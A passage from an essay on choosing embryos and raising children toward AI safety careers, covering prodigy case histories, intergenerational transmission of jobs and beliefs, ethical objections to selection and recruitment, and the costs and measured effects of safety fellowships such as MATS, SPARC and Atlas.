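The best-known child was Doron Blake, born in 1982, whom Plotz profiled in Slate's *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity* when Blake was eighteen. Blake was a mathematical prodigy, and a tester had put his IQ at around 180 when he was six. His mother set almost no rules and did not push him to study, but she let reporters follow him from birth. He estimated that he had given 100 interviews. Graham sent him books and took the family to dinner. At college, Blake dropped mathematics and science for religion and music, and he hoped to teach at his old boarding school. He said that the expectations had kept him from feeling free to be what he wanted, and that he might have been drawn to science if he had not been a prodigy.

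Another boy, whom Plotz called Tom, told friends at fifteen that he was going to wrestling school. His mother responded by telling him where he came from and that his genes made him better than that. Tom spent years looking for a Nobel laureate father. By the time he found the donor who had lied about his IQ, living in squalor, Tom was a teenage father working long hours. A third boy, aged fourteen, thought that knowing his origins might have encouraged him to improve his grades, but that it was not his main reason.

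Parents of enhanced children will face the same choice about what to tell them. Telling children they were selected for intelligence might encourage some and burden others. Graham's bank also cannot show how many such children end up serving humanity, because Plotz finished his book when the oldest were in their early twenties.

### Why famous cases mislead

These stories survive because something remarkable happened in them. Biographers rarely write about a child who learned Greek at four and then led an ordinary, fairly contented life. If a thousand families tried to raise a reformer, and ten produced someone like Mill and ten someone like Sidis, readers would hear about those twenty and not the other 980.

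Failures can be as newsworthy as successes. The judges in the Sidis case held that the public still had a legitimate interest in whether he had fulfilled his early promise. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Child Prodigies Who Became 20th-Century Celebrities* calls him the poster child for the perils of early fame, but also describes other prodigies whose lives went very differently. Norbert Wiener, whose father also taught him intensively from an early age, was at Harvard at the same time as Sidis and later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Either man's life, taken alone, would give a misleading picture of early teaching.

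Large samples of ordinary families are less vivid but more useful. They also let researchers look separately at what children do for a living, what they believe and what kind of work they enjoy.

### How often jobs and beliefs pass to children

Children enter a parent's occupation more often than chance would predict, but most do something else. Quoctrung Bui and Claire Cain Miller of the New York Times used a long-running American survey to calculate in 2017 that working sons were 2.7 times as likely as other people to have their father's job, and daughters were 1.8 times as likely to have their mother's. The link is stronger in some professions. Maria Polyakova and colleagues reported in 2020 that 20 percent of Swedish doctors born in the 1980s had a parent who was a doctor, up from 6 percent of those born in the 1950s.

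Parents and neighbors can also pass on a specialty. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked American patents to tax records and found that inventors' children were about nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, and tended to patent in the same narrow fields as their parents. Where children grew up mattered too. Among people working in Boston, those raised in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those raised in Minneapolis, a center for medical devices, were especially likely to patent in that field. These differences are too specific for general ability to explain well, and probably come from knowing people who do a particular kind of work.

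Beliefs often pass from parents to children, but the resemblance weakens with age. In a 2019 survey of American teenagers and their parents, the Pew Research Center found that about eight in ten teenagers with a Protestant or Catholic parent shared that parent's affiliation. But 43 percent of the parents said religion was very important in their lives, compared with 24 percent of the teenagers. Pew later found that 35 percent of American adults had left their childhood religion.

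In a 2005 study of adult male twins, Laura Koenig and colleagues measured how much the family's influence on religiousness fades by adulthood. Twin researchers compare identical with fraternal twins to estimate how much of the variation in a trait comes from genes and how much from the shared environment, meaning whatever besides genes makes children raised together alike. The shared environment accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in the men's religiousness as adolescents, which they reported from memory, but only 18 percent of the variation in their religiousness as adults.

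Parents pass on party loyalty much more reliably than most other political attitudes. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed American high school seniors and their parents in 1965, and found a correlation between parent and child of 0.47 for party loyalty but only 0.12 for cynicism about politics. Elias Dinas showed in 2014 that children from very political homes were more likely to adopt their parents' views, but also more likely to abandon them in early adulthood. Such children pay attention to politics, so they notice when new events and new friends give them reasons to change their minds.

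Families have the least influence over which kinds of work their children enjoy. Betsworth, Bouchard and colleagues (1994) combined data from twins, adoptive families and biological families who had taken tests of vocational interests. They attributed about 36 percent of the variation in interests to genes, 9 percent to the environment that siblings share, and the remaining 55 percent to experiences they do not share and errors in the tests.

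Careers seem easier for parents to influence than interests. Matthew Lindquist, Joeri Sol and Mirjam van Praag (2015) found in Swedish adoption records that having an entrepreneur for a parent raised a child's chance of becoming one by about 60 percent. Influences after birth accounted for twice as much of this increase as influences before birth. One plausible reason is that parents can do little about what interests a child, but can show the child that a career exists, how people enter it and whom to ask for help.

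### Raising children who know about AI risk

Parents who worry about AI could offer their children most of what seems to work. They could teach their children mathematics and programming early, explain the arguments about AI, and introduce them to people who do safety research. They could also be warm, unlike James Mill. Vern Bengtson, who followed American families for 35 years, found that children who felt close to their parents were more likely to keep the family's religion.

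The Swedish figures allow a rough guess at the effect. Influences after birth accounted for two thirds of the 60 percent increase, or an increase of about 40 percent. Suppose again that 30 percent of enhanced AI researchers would choose safety work anyway, and that parents who do safety work raise their children's chances of choosing it by the same proportion. The share would rise to 42 percent, or six more people in a group of 50, compared with fewer than two from selecting embryos for personality. That assumes all 50 have such parents. If only five did, the expected gain would be about half a person. Entrepreneurship is only loosely comparable to safety work, and parents who merely approve of safety work would probably have less influence than parents who do it.

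Skill, values and a job can each pass to a child without the others. Programming lessons prepare a child equally well for safety work and capabilities work. A child may also accept everything the parents say about the danger and still join a company that builds advanced AI, believing that careful people should be the ones to build it. Founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety among their reasons for starting those companies. Parents who want their child to become a safety researcher would have to pass on a view about which jobs reduce the danger, which is much more specific than a religion or a party. That view may also be out of date by the time the child looks for work.

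Some parents may push too hard. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen lists the worry that people who use enhancement early may be unusually confident, hostile to regulation and inclined to enlist their children in their causes. He is thinking of reckless technology, including AGI, so such parents could easily steer more children into capabilities research than into safety research. Even a good cause might suffer if the children came to resent it. Joel Feinberg's right to an open future raises a separate question, whether parents have the right to recruit their children at all.

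Benson-Tilsen also worries that if the first strongly enhanced people formed a close community, they might make the same mistakes about AI and check one another's reasoning less. They might crowd into AGI research instead of spreading across many fields. The public might trust them too much, and they might persuade it to let them build AGI. He lists these as possible dangers without predicting them, and no such community exists yet to study.

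Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose 51 researchers vote on whether a plan for a powerful AI is safe, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time. If they all learned the same answer from the same few adults, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, however many researchers vote. The group's accuracy would fall towards 70 percent if parents gave their children the same books, friends and summer camps, or if states gathered gifted children in special boarding schools.

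Parents could reduce this risk by letting their children spend time with capable people who disagree with the family. Such people did much to help Mill revise his father's creed. In his early twenties he befriended some of his opponents in a London debating society, who were followers of the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge. One of them, John Sterling, later told Mill that he and others had thought of him as a "made" man, who could only repeat the opinions stamped on him, until they heard him defend Wordsworth.

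## Whether parents may choose or raise a child for a cause

Suppose both parents of the girl born in 2027 are frightened of advanced AI. They choose the embryo with the highest intelligence score from their five, and they bring her up in the hope that she will do safety research. Judging by earlier families, they may well fail, and even if they succeed, they may have wronged her.

Parents who want a child to work on AI safety could do three separate things. They could raise the child's ability by choosing the embryo and teaching mathematics early. They could shape the child's motives through what they teach the child to care about or, if anyone learns how, by selecting for temperament. They could also demand that career by making their money or affection depend on it. Few of the objections philosophers have raised apply equally to all three.

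### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children hold some rights "in trust". A small child cannot yet exercise an adult's right to choose her own religion and work, but other people can violate that right in advance by closing off the choice. Feinberg compared this to cutting off the legs of a baby who has not learned to walk. He called these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future.

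One of Feinberg's test cases was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Eight years of school prepare a child for Amish farm life and little else. As *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains, Feinberg wanted someone to act as a trustee for such children, against their parents if necessary.

The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, sets out the reasoning that Feinberg seems to have had in mind:

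1. An adult's autonomy rights protect certain choices, such as the choice of work.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for her without a very strong justification.
3. A child who grows into an autonomous adult will have these rights.
4. So it will be wrong for others to make these choices for her when she is grown.
5. So it is wrong for others to make them for her now.

Millum rejects the last step, arguing that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it does not matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A young child has not yet made any autonomous decision for others to respect. Millum thinks the comparison with cutting off a baby's legs is misleading, because that is already an assault and destroys an ability, whereas most parental decisions only narrow the child's options.

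Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Millum replies that this would make it wrong for a mother to take a good job in another city if her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler make the milder claim that parents must leave a child with a reasonable range of opportunities, the skills to pursue them and the ability to think critically about them. Millum finds this more plausible, but points out that Feinberg's argument gives no way to determine how wide the range must be.

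The couple's choice of embryo passes either version, because a more intelligent girl will probably have more careers open to her. Early mathematics lessons pass too, unless they take up so much of her childhood that she can do nothing else.

Shaping their daughter's motives is harder to judge, and Millum argues that a right derived from adult autonomy cannot settle whether the couple may do it. Adults have no right against all influence on their preferences. Anyone may tell a whisky drinker that heavy drinking causes cancer, but nobody may secretly hypnotize him to remove the craving. By the same reasoning, the couple may explain to their daughter why they fear AI, but may not brainwash her until she cannot think for herself.

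Once the child is an adult, she has the full right to choose her work. Parents who refuse to pay for a music degree still leave her free to find the money elsewhere, whereas William Sidis's parents took away their grown son's freedom by confining him in a sanatorium. A threat to stop loving her falls somewhere between these cases, and it is wrong more because of what parents owe their children than because of how many careers remain open to her.

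### Abilities that serve most lives

Buchanan and his co-authors also defend giving children general-purpose abilities, which help with nearly any plan of life. If the girl can use her intelligence for whatever she later wants, her parents have not decided how she should live. Their private purpose does not affect which embryo they pick, because a couple who only wanted a child to do well at school would choose the same one. A tendency to worry about catastrophes is different, since it would help her in some lives and make her miserable in others.

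The legal scholar Dov Fox (2009), in *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics*, argues that this defense would justify too much. He calls abilities such as general intelligence and resistance to disease "natural primary goods", after the philosopher John Rawls's term for things like rights and income that people want whatever else they want. Liberal governments already make parents provide schooling and health care because children need both to become autonomous. Fox argues that the same reason would justify making parents use safe and effective genetic methods to improve these abilities. He does not recommend this, and thinks that a theory that leads to compulsory eugenics must be mistaken.

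A liberal can answer that compulsory embryo selection would force women to take hormones and have their eggs collected, which is far more intrusive than making children go to school. That answer is good in 2026 but would be much weaker if laboratories learned to make eggs from blood or skin cells. Fox's argument gives the couple no reason to stop, because they are acting freely, but it does give other people a reason to be careful about how they defend the couple.

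### Being chosen by someone

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that genetic design could damage a person's freedom even when the traits were useful. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he assumed that free people must be able to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. In his view, a daughter can argue with the way her parents raised her and gradually free herself from it, but she cannot do that with a decision they made about her genes before she existed. Habermas concluded that she would have to regard her parents as co-authors of her life, and that she and they could never quite be equals.

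A common reply is that leaving a child's genes to chance is no fairer than choosing them. Nobody chooses their own genome, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has argued that there is no neutral default, only random inheritance and the pressures of evolution. Habermas could answer that a child whose genes were left to chance has no designer to disappoint. Doron Blake, who was conceived through the Nobel sperm bank, felt burdened by people's expectations, but the adults around him could have spared him most of them.

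Habermas's argument also depends on a clear line between what grows naturally and what people manufacture. Fenton replies in *Liberal Eugenics & Human Nature* that, because of modern medicine, we can no longer take that line for granted. The girl's case is hard to place because her parents did not write any of her genes, but they did pick her from five embryos that chance had produced, for a small expected gain in IQ. She could not point to any one thought or ambition as something they had put there. If they had instead selected her for anxiety about machines, she would have much better grounds for calling them co-authors.

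Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, is more concerned with the parents. In *The Case against Perfection*, first published as an essay in 2004, he argues that good parents accept a child as a gift. They are ready to love a child whose qualities they did not choose, which he calls "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William May. He thinks parents who choose those qualities are trying to master what they should accept, and he fears that their love will become conditional. He has the same objection to parents who push their children through test preparation and constant lessons. So he would criticize the couple for the mathematics drills as well as for choosing the embryo, and James Mill for teaching his son Greek at three.

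May himself thought that parental love has two sides, one that accepts the child and one that tries to improve her. Parents who only accepted their daughter would not make her do her homework. Sandel has identified a real danger, but whether choosing an embryo makes it worse is partly a factual question that nobody has the evidence to answer. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* describes IVF patients who wondered how people would feel if the "best" embryo did not lead to a pregnancy. A couple in that position might raise a child knowing that they had ranked her embryo third.

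Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, offers a way to keep Sandel's concern without condemning all selection. He replies to a UNESCO bioethics committee, which held in 2015 that selecting for non-medical traits endangers the equal dignity of human beings. Gurcan would generally respect parents' choices, but not a choice that expresses unwillingness to love and care for the child. The couple's choice meets this standard if they would be delighted for their child to become a safety researcher but still happy if the child became a baker. If they would feel cheated by that outcome, they are demanding a particular career, even if they never tell the child so.

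### Whether selection can wrong the child

Anyone who objects on the girl's behalf to the choice of embryo faces the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. *Exploring Repro‐Timing Harm and Benefit* gives its premise, that each person could only have come from one particular sperm and egg. If the couple had chosen another embryo, this girl would not have existed, and they would have had a different child rather than a less gifted or freer version of her. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the choice left her worse off.

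The same reasoning does not excuse what parents do to a child who already exists. *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability* illustrates the difference with spinal muscular atrophy, a severe inherited disease. Gene therapy helps the child who has the disease, whereas embryo selection leads to the birth of a different child. The couple's daughter would still be the same person if they had raised her differently, so if they ruin her childhood with drills, she can complain that they made her worse off.

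Even for selection, the non-identity problem does not show that every choice is acceptable. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane argue that parents have reason to choose the child with the best prospects because this makes the world better, even though it does not make that child better off. In an example retold in *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions?*, parents can bring either a "bundle of joy" or a "bundle of suffering" into the world, and clearly ought to choose the joy. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* notes that parents who break an impersonal rule of this kind do wrong without wronging the child. Habermas and Sandel can also maintain their objections, which are to the relationship that selection creates and do not depend on the girl being worse off.

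### Children conceived to help someone else

Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. This rule allows the couple to want their daughter to help save humanity, even though that sounds like using her, as long as they also treat her as an end. In a passage quoted in *Why and How to Prefer a Causal Account of Parenthood*, Kant says that parents bring a person into the world without his consent, and therefore owe it to him to make him content with his condition as far as they can. A Kantian would ask whether the couple accept that duty whatever their daughter decides to do.

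Doctors and regulators have dealt with parents who selected a child partly for someone else's sake. Molly Nash, a girl from Colorado, had Fanconi anemia, an inherited disease that destroys the bone marrow. Her parents had their IVF embryos tested to find one without the disease whose tissue matched hers. Her brother Adam was born in August 2000, and doctors successfully treated Molly with blood cells from his umbilical cord.

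British regulators at first allowed parents to test embryos for a tissue match with a sick sibling only when testing could also spare the new child an inherited disease. In 2002 they turned down the Whitaker family, whose son Charlie had a rare anemia that he had apparently not inherited, because the test would not benefit the embryo. The Whitakers went to Chicago, and in 2003 they had a son whose tissue matched Charlie's. The regulator dropped that requirement in 2004, and Parliament wrote tissue matching into law in 2008. The law does not allow parents to select a child as a source of whole organs, and a separate authority must approve any bone marrow donation by a child too young to consent.

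This precedent supports the couple's case to some extent, because it shows that a liberal country can let parents choose an embryo for another person's benefit, even when the test does nothing for the embryo. But giving cord blood places no burden on a newborn, and Adam had done what his sister needed within weeks of his birth, whereas a career lasts forty years. The Nashes also got the cells regardless of what kind of person Adam became. The couple's plan works only if their daughter wants to carry it out, so they will be tempted to keep pressuring her, and no authority will check how hard they press. Few researchers have followed tissue donors into adulthood, so there is little evidence of how these children later feel about it.

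### Recruiting a child to a contested cause

In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), the British political philosopher Matthew Clayton argues that parents should not enroll a child in a contested religion or way of life before she can decide for herself. This objection concerns upbringing, so it applies even when parents have not tested embryos. Clayton starts from the liberal principle that governments should not use their power to impose a religion or an idea of the good life that reasonable citizens reject. Parents, like governments, have great power over people who never agreed to it and cannot leave, so he applies the principle to them too, even in the case of infant baptism. Parents may still teach moral rules that everyone ought to accept, such as respect for other people's rights.

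Concern about AI does not fit neatly into either category. Whether advanced AI is likely to kill everyone is a factual question on which experts disagree, and the couple can teach it as one, with the counterarguments. The rule that people should not gamble with strangers' lives belongs to the morality that Clayton allows. The belief that alignment research is the best thing anyone can do with a life is much closer to a creed. Parents could move from teaching one of these to teaching another without noticing. If they take their daughter to protests when she is nine, spend every holiday with people who share their fears, and tell her that they chose her to help save the world, they have committed her to the cause before she could decide for herself whether to join it.

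Many people will find Clayton's rule too strict, since it condemns most religious families. His comparison with government is also imperfect, because citizens already have convictions that a government might override, while a small child does not and has to get her first ideas about what matters from somebody. Millum thinks parents who refused to make any value judgements would be neglecting their child's moral education. Still, a weaker rule seems right. The more reasonable people dispute a belief, and the harder it would be for a child to leave the group that holds it, the more her parents owe her a fair hearing of the other side. This gives the couple another reason, besides the risk of shared errors, to let their child spend time with people who disagree with them about AI.

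### Choosing a child for other people's sake

Some philosophers think parents should consider other people when they choose an embryo. Under Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. Douglas and Devolder (2013), in *Procreative Altruism*, add that parents have a significant moral reason to choose the child who will do the most for the well-being of others.

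Douglas and Devolder ask readers to imagine a couple with two embryos that would become Paul and Liza. Both would have good lives. Paul's genes would make him more likely to break a promise when nobody would find out, so he would do somewhat better for himself, while Liza would do much more for other people. It seems plausible that the couple have some reason to choose Liza. People already expect parents to raise children who will treat others well, and Douglas and Devolder see selection as a natural extension of this.

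Douglas and Devolder also answer the Kantian objection. Most people accept that a couple may have a child partly for their own fulfillment, or to give an older child a companion, as long as they also respect the new child as an end. Douglas and Devolder do not say how much weight other people's welfare should carry. It might only break ties between embryos with equally good prospects.

Procreative altruism may not support choosing the most intelligent embryo. Douglas and Devolder stress that the effects of a trait depend on a person's circumstances and other traits. Competitiveness, for example, may drive an able person to great achievements but leave a less able one frustrated. Similarly, intelligence helps other people only if it is used well. If capabilities work does as much harm as safety work does good, the girl's expected effect within AI is positive only if she is more likely than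 not to choose safety. Even with the 42 percent chance guessed earlier for children of safety researchers, her expected effect would be negative, so altruism would count against choosing the cleverest embryo unless the good she might do outside AI outweighed that harm. If capabilities work did only a quarter as much harm, altruism would favor that embryo.

So parents who appeal to the good of humanity need some reason to expect that their daughter will want to do good and will be right about how. That gives them a motive to shape what she wants as well as raise her ability, and Habermas's and Clayton's objections are much stronger against shaping what she wants.

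Douglas and Devolder admit that a state expecting large social benefits would also have an incentive to force parents to follow their principle, so the risk of coercive eugenics could be a decisive objection to it in illiberal societies. They think liberal democracies protect reproductive freedom well, but do not rule out the danger there. The incentive would be very strong if officials believed that human survival depended on enhanced researchers.

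### Genomic liberty and the obedient daughter

Benson-Tilsen shares this fear of the state. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, he proposes limiting governments by giving parents a right to choose their children's genomes, comparable to the right to free speech. The right would not imply that every choice is a good one, and other people could still criticize the parents. He says he knows next to nothing about law and expects to change his mind on parts of the proposal.

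He gives extra protection to what he calls altruistic liberty, which covers well-informed choices that a reasonable person would recognize as aimed at giving the child a life that benefits others. His example is raising the chance that a child will contribute to important scientific advances, which is almost exactly what the couple are doing. He also gives parents a strong right to pass on their own traits, including religious or political leanings, so two worriers could presumably choose an embryo likely to become a worrier, if anyone could identify one. He gives very strong protection to the right not to use the technology at all. That right would rule out the compulsory enhancement Fox describes, but it does not refute Fox's claim that liberal theory leads to it.

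Governments could still ban some choices, including any that would permanently silence a child. Benson-Tilsen's example is a child so obedient that she is incapable of communicating anything she has not been told to. His scheme depends on children growing up and saying what they think of their parents' choices. If many people with the same selected trait said they wished they did not have it, future parents, clinics and perhaps lawmakers could take notice. A silenced child could not say this, so nobody would learn that something had gone wrong.

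The principle only weakly protects parents' choices from the professional rules of doctors and clinics. In an online discussion, Benson-Tilsen said that clinics should not offer to make a child extremely obedient. He thought most would refuse, though he was not certain, and added that nobody knows how to do it. The law might therefore leave parents free to ask for a fairly obedient child, and he would rely on clinics to refuse such requests.

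A critic in that discussion wanted a firmer barrier and described two versions of a girl called Sally, whose very conservative parents want her to carry on the family's values. Her parents select for better abilities in both versions, but in one they also select for conformity and social anxiety instead of leaving her with an ordinary personality. The critic expected the ordinary Sally to be grateful, but thought the conforming Sally's values would be almost entirely up to her parents, and wanted to ban research that could make such a choice possible. The critic later accepted selecting for wisdom, kindness and courage, which help with most sets of values.

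Benson-Tilsen replied that parents already influence their children's personalities in many ways, and that personality is harder to change genetically than IQ. He also said that the conforming Sally could speak for herself. Her parents would have to tell her what they had chosen, and she could then be outraged and say so. The critic answered that a very conformist person might be too afraid of her community to say what she wanted. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that it was hard to know how to weigh the testimony of children whose parents had chosen such traits. After another conversation, he said he would think more about banning research into traits that an oppressive regime could use to keep its people subjugated.

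The critic has found a gap in the proposal. The exception for silencing covers a child who cannot say what she thinks, but Sally can speak and is just very unlikely to disagree. Making a child more obedient would make her testimony less reliable long before the exception applied. If a thousand women like Sally said they were glad of their parents' choice, it would be hard to tell whether they were happy or just compliant.

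The couple who fear AI also have a practical reason not to want a daughter like Sally. She would agree with them about AI whether they were right or wrong. A woman selected for conformity would be among the least likely to catch the kind of mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers will catch.

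## Fellowships and recruitment that leave people free

People other than her parents could also interest the girl born in 2027 in AI safety. She might attend a summer school for gifted students at sixteen and win a research fellowship at twenty-two. These programs would give her arguments about AI, friends who take those arguments seriously, money to live on and perhaps an introduction to an employer. She would not sign anything that commits her to the work.

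*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker at the large foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tells the stories of several people who entered the field this way. One of them, Adam Kaufman, had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, where he made most of his close friends. On a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety lab Redwood Research, and he later did a fellowship there. He enjoyed it so much that he took time off from college, and he still works at Redwood.

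Asya suspects that people who have only read about the subject online begin to see a career change as possible when they meet others at the same stage of life. Personal attention matters too. One man who attended a workshop in 2022 said the organizers spent an almost absurd amount on each person, which he took as a sign that it was worthwhile for him in particular to think about AI risk.

### Finding able people without a register

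Nobody keeps a public register of enhanced people. Screening companies have records of their customers, but the customers are the parents. A company that is still in business sixteen years later could ask the parents to pass on an invitation.

In the US, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers with fifteen or more workers from using genetic information in hiring and, with narrow exceptions, from requesting or buying it. An embryo's intelligence score would very probably count as genetic information. The law governs employment, so it might not apply to a charity that runs a summer school, but a charity that asked teenagers for their embryo reports would soon lose their parents' trust.

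Some enhanced people will have good reasons to keep their enhancement private. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that if enhancement is controversial, enhanced people may face persecution and become antisocial or reckless as a result. A list of their names would make persecution easier.

A program can avoid these problems by selecting for ability, which the work requires. The share of enhanced people it reaches then depends on how strong the enhancement was. Suppose that 1 percent of a generation came from selected embryos, that selection added 7 IQ points, and that a program picks at random from everyone above 145. About one in 170 of the enhanced group would score above 145, compared with one in 740 of everyone else, so enhanced people would fill about 4 percent of the places, or five in a class of 120. If the same 1 percent had gained 30 points, about one in six of them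 would score above 145, and they would fill slightly more than half the places.

Tests of ability are only a rough guide to who will do good research. MATS, the best-known fellowship for new safety researchers, has used a standard coding test. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of its application data, found that test scores predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated the fellows' work. Everything in the applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the differences in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures understate the value of testing, because mentors rate only the people who got in, after the weakest applicants have been rejected. Still, a program that took only the highest scorers would miss many of the best researchers.

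### Summer schools and scholarships for teenagers

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free two-week camp, mainly for high school students who excel at mathematics. In 2015 it cost only about $90,000 to run, because most of the instructors were volunteers. They included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then graduate students and later prominent in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) explains a grant of $304,000 over two years. The foundation hoped the camp would interest students in AI risk and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It admitted it could not easily assess a three-year-old program whose students were still at school. Those students are now in their late twenties, so someone could find out what work they do.

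SPARC has a European counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Non-Trivial offers a cheaper model, an online fellowship in which teenagers work on a project about a major world problem.

The Atlas Fellowship was much more ambitious. According to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, its founders planned to give about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer program. In 2022 it ran five eleven-day sessions near San Francisco for 111 students from 18 countries. The next year it cut the scholarship to $10,000. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million and later $1.8 million more, and EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* lists another $5 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If Atlas had spent all of this on two summers of students, it would have spent about $56,000 per student.

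Co-founder Jonas Vollmer announced the program's end in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). He gave three reasons. First, funders were no longer likely to pay for the hundreds of students a year he had wanted to reach. He did not mention the collapse of FTX a year earlier. Second, the program had helped its students take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. Third, AI was advancing so quickly that he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on its safety themselves.

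Other funding for this age group has also shrunk. Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $700,000 in 2022, but Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024) describes a 2024 grant of $180,000 as an "exit grant". Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* supported altruistic students from abroad who wanted to attend top American and British universities. The foundation offered seven scholarships in 2022–23 and has since closed the program permanently. Asya still considers workshops for young people badly neglected given their past impact. An enhanced child born in 2027 will reach the age for such camps in the early 2040s, so someone will have to keep the camps going until then or start new ones.

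### Fellowships and grants for adults

Programs for adults have grown quickly. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, including some at the large AI companies. In four years it trained 446 fellows, who have co-written more than 150 papers. It says that about 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and that around 10 percent have co-founded start-ups in the field, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and around 120 got offers. Fellows received $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. MATS then moved from two cohorts a year to three.

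Anthropic's fellowship began with 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Each spends four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company, and receives a stipend of about $65,000 and a computing budget of about $60,000 for that period. Anthropic reports that more than 65 percent of fellows have published work from the program, and that over 35 percent of those in past cohorts took full-time safety jobs at the company.

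Career grants suit people who need time more than teaching. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for degrees, unpaid internships or a few months of study, and is meant for people who cannot find the money elsewhere. For example, a grant let Alexandra Souly leave her job as a software engineer at Microsoft for a master's degree in machine learning. She now tests models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. The Coefficient Giving team that handles this kind of work also funds MATS, student groups and conferences, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

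### How many careers a program changes

A program that admits people who already want to work on safety will have impressive alumni even if it changes nobody's mind. The 80 percent figure for MATS is therefore weak evidence of its effect. Some of those fellows would have entered the field another way, perhaps through another fellowship. Christopher Clay found that 21.5 percent of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine such programs had done more than one.

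In 2023, a team at Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most shaped their careers. Without prompting, 60 percent named something the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups came first with 82 people, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours with 66. Seven people named ESPR, six named MATS and six named Atlas, although MATS and Atlas were still new. This is decent evidence that such programs matter to people who stay in the field, but the survey left out everyone who attended one and then went into unrelated work.

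Some people credit these programs with saving them time. Bryce Cai, who now tests AI models for biological risks, estimated that he would have moved into that work several months later without his career grant. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving said that a grant and a fellowship jumpstarted his career, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much a program's impact depends on what people would have done without it. According to MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), the organization directs tens of millions of dollars a year toward safety research. If that means $20 million, spread over three cohorts of 120, each fellow costs about $56,000. The calculation also assumes that 2,200 people apply for a cohort, all 120 who get offers accept, 96 of them (80 percent) go into safety work, and 70 percent of those whose careers the program changed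 are still in safety work ten years later.

| Fellows who would have done safety work anyway | Careers changed | Still in safety work after ten years | Cost per lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (30%) | 60 | 42 | $160,000 |
| 72 (60%) | 24 | 17 | $400,000 |
| 90 (75%) | 6 | 4 | $1.6 million |

A cohort that looks just as successful could thus cost ten times as much per lasting change in one case as in another. Bringing people into the field sooner adds a small gain. In the middle case, if the program also brings in the other 72 people six months early, it gains 36 years of work, or about one extra career.

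If five of the 120 fellows were enhanced, in the middle case the program would change one of their careers. To move five of the 50 enhanced AI researchers imagined earlier from capabilities to safety, it would have to admit 25 of the 50. Most of the 50 would first have to hear of the program and apply, and those already set on capabilities work are the least likely to apply.

A lottery could replace these guesses with a measurement. In the summer of 2026, MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list. It could have admitted its 60 strongest applicants as usual and drawn lots for the other 60 places among everyone else who got an offer or a place on the list. Researchers would then follow winners and losers for several years and count how many in each group did safety work, capabilities work or something else. Because chance alone decided who won, any large difference between the groups would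 be the effect of winning a place. The comparison would account for other fellowships that losers might find.

With about 60 people in each group, the margin of error would be around 16 percentage points, so a 20-point effect would be barely detectable. Pooling three cohorts would cut the margin to about 9 points. The lottery would provide little evidence about the strongest applicants or teenagers. But it would do little to lower the quality of fellows, since applications predict so poorly which fellows mentors will rate highly. MATS admits that its understanding of its impact is too qualitative, and in September 2026 it advertised for an analyst to estimate what difference an additional fellow makes.

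### What AI companies can offer

AI companies can look for the same people with the same tests, and they have far more money. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in senior roles had received offers on that scale. The gap is smaller early in a career. Anthropic pays its fellows at a rate of about $200,000 a year, while MATS pays $60,000 plus housing and meals. MATS advertised an analyst job at $140,000 to $185,000.

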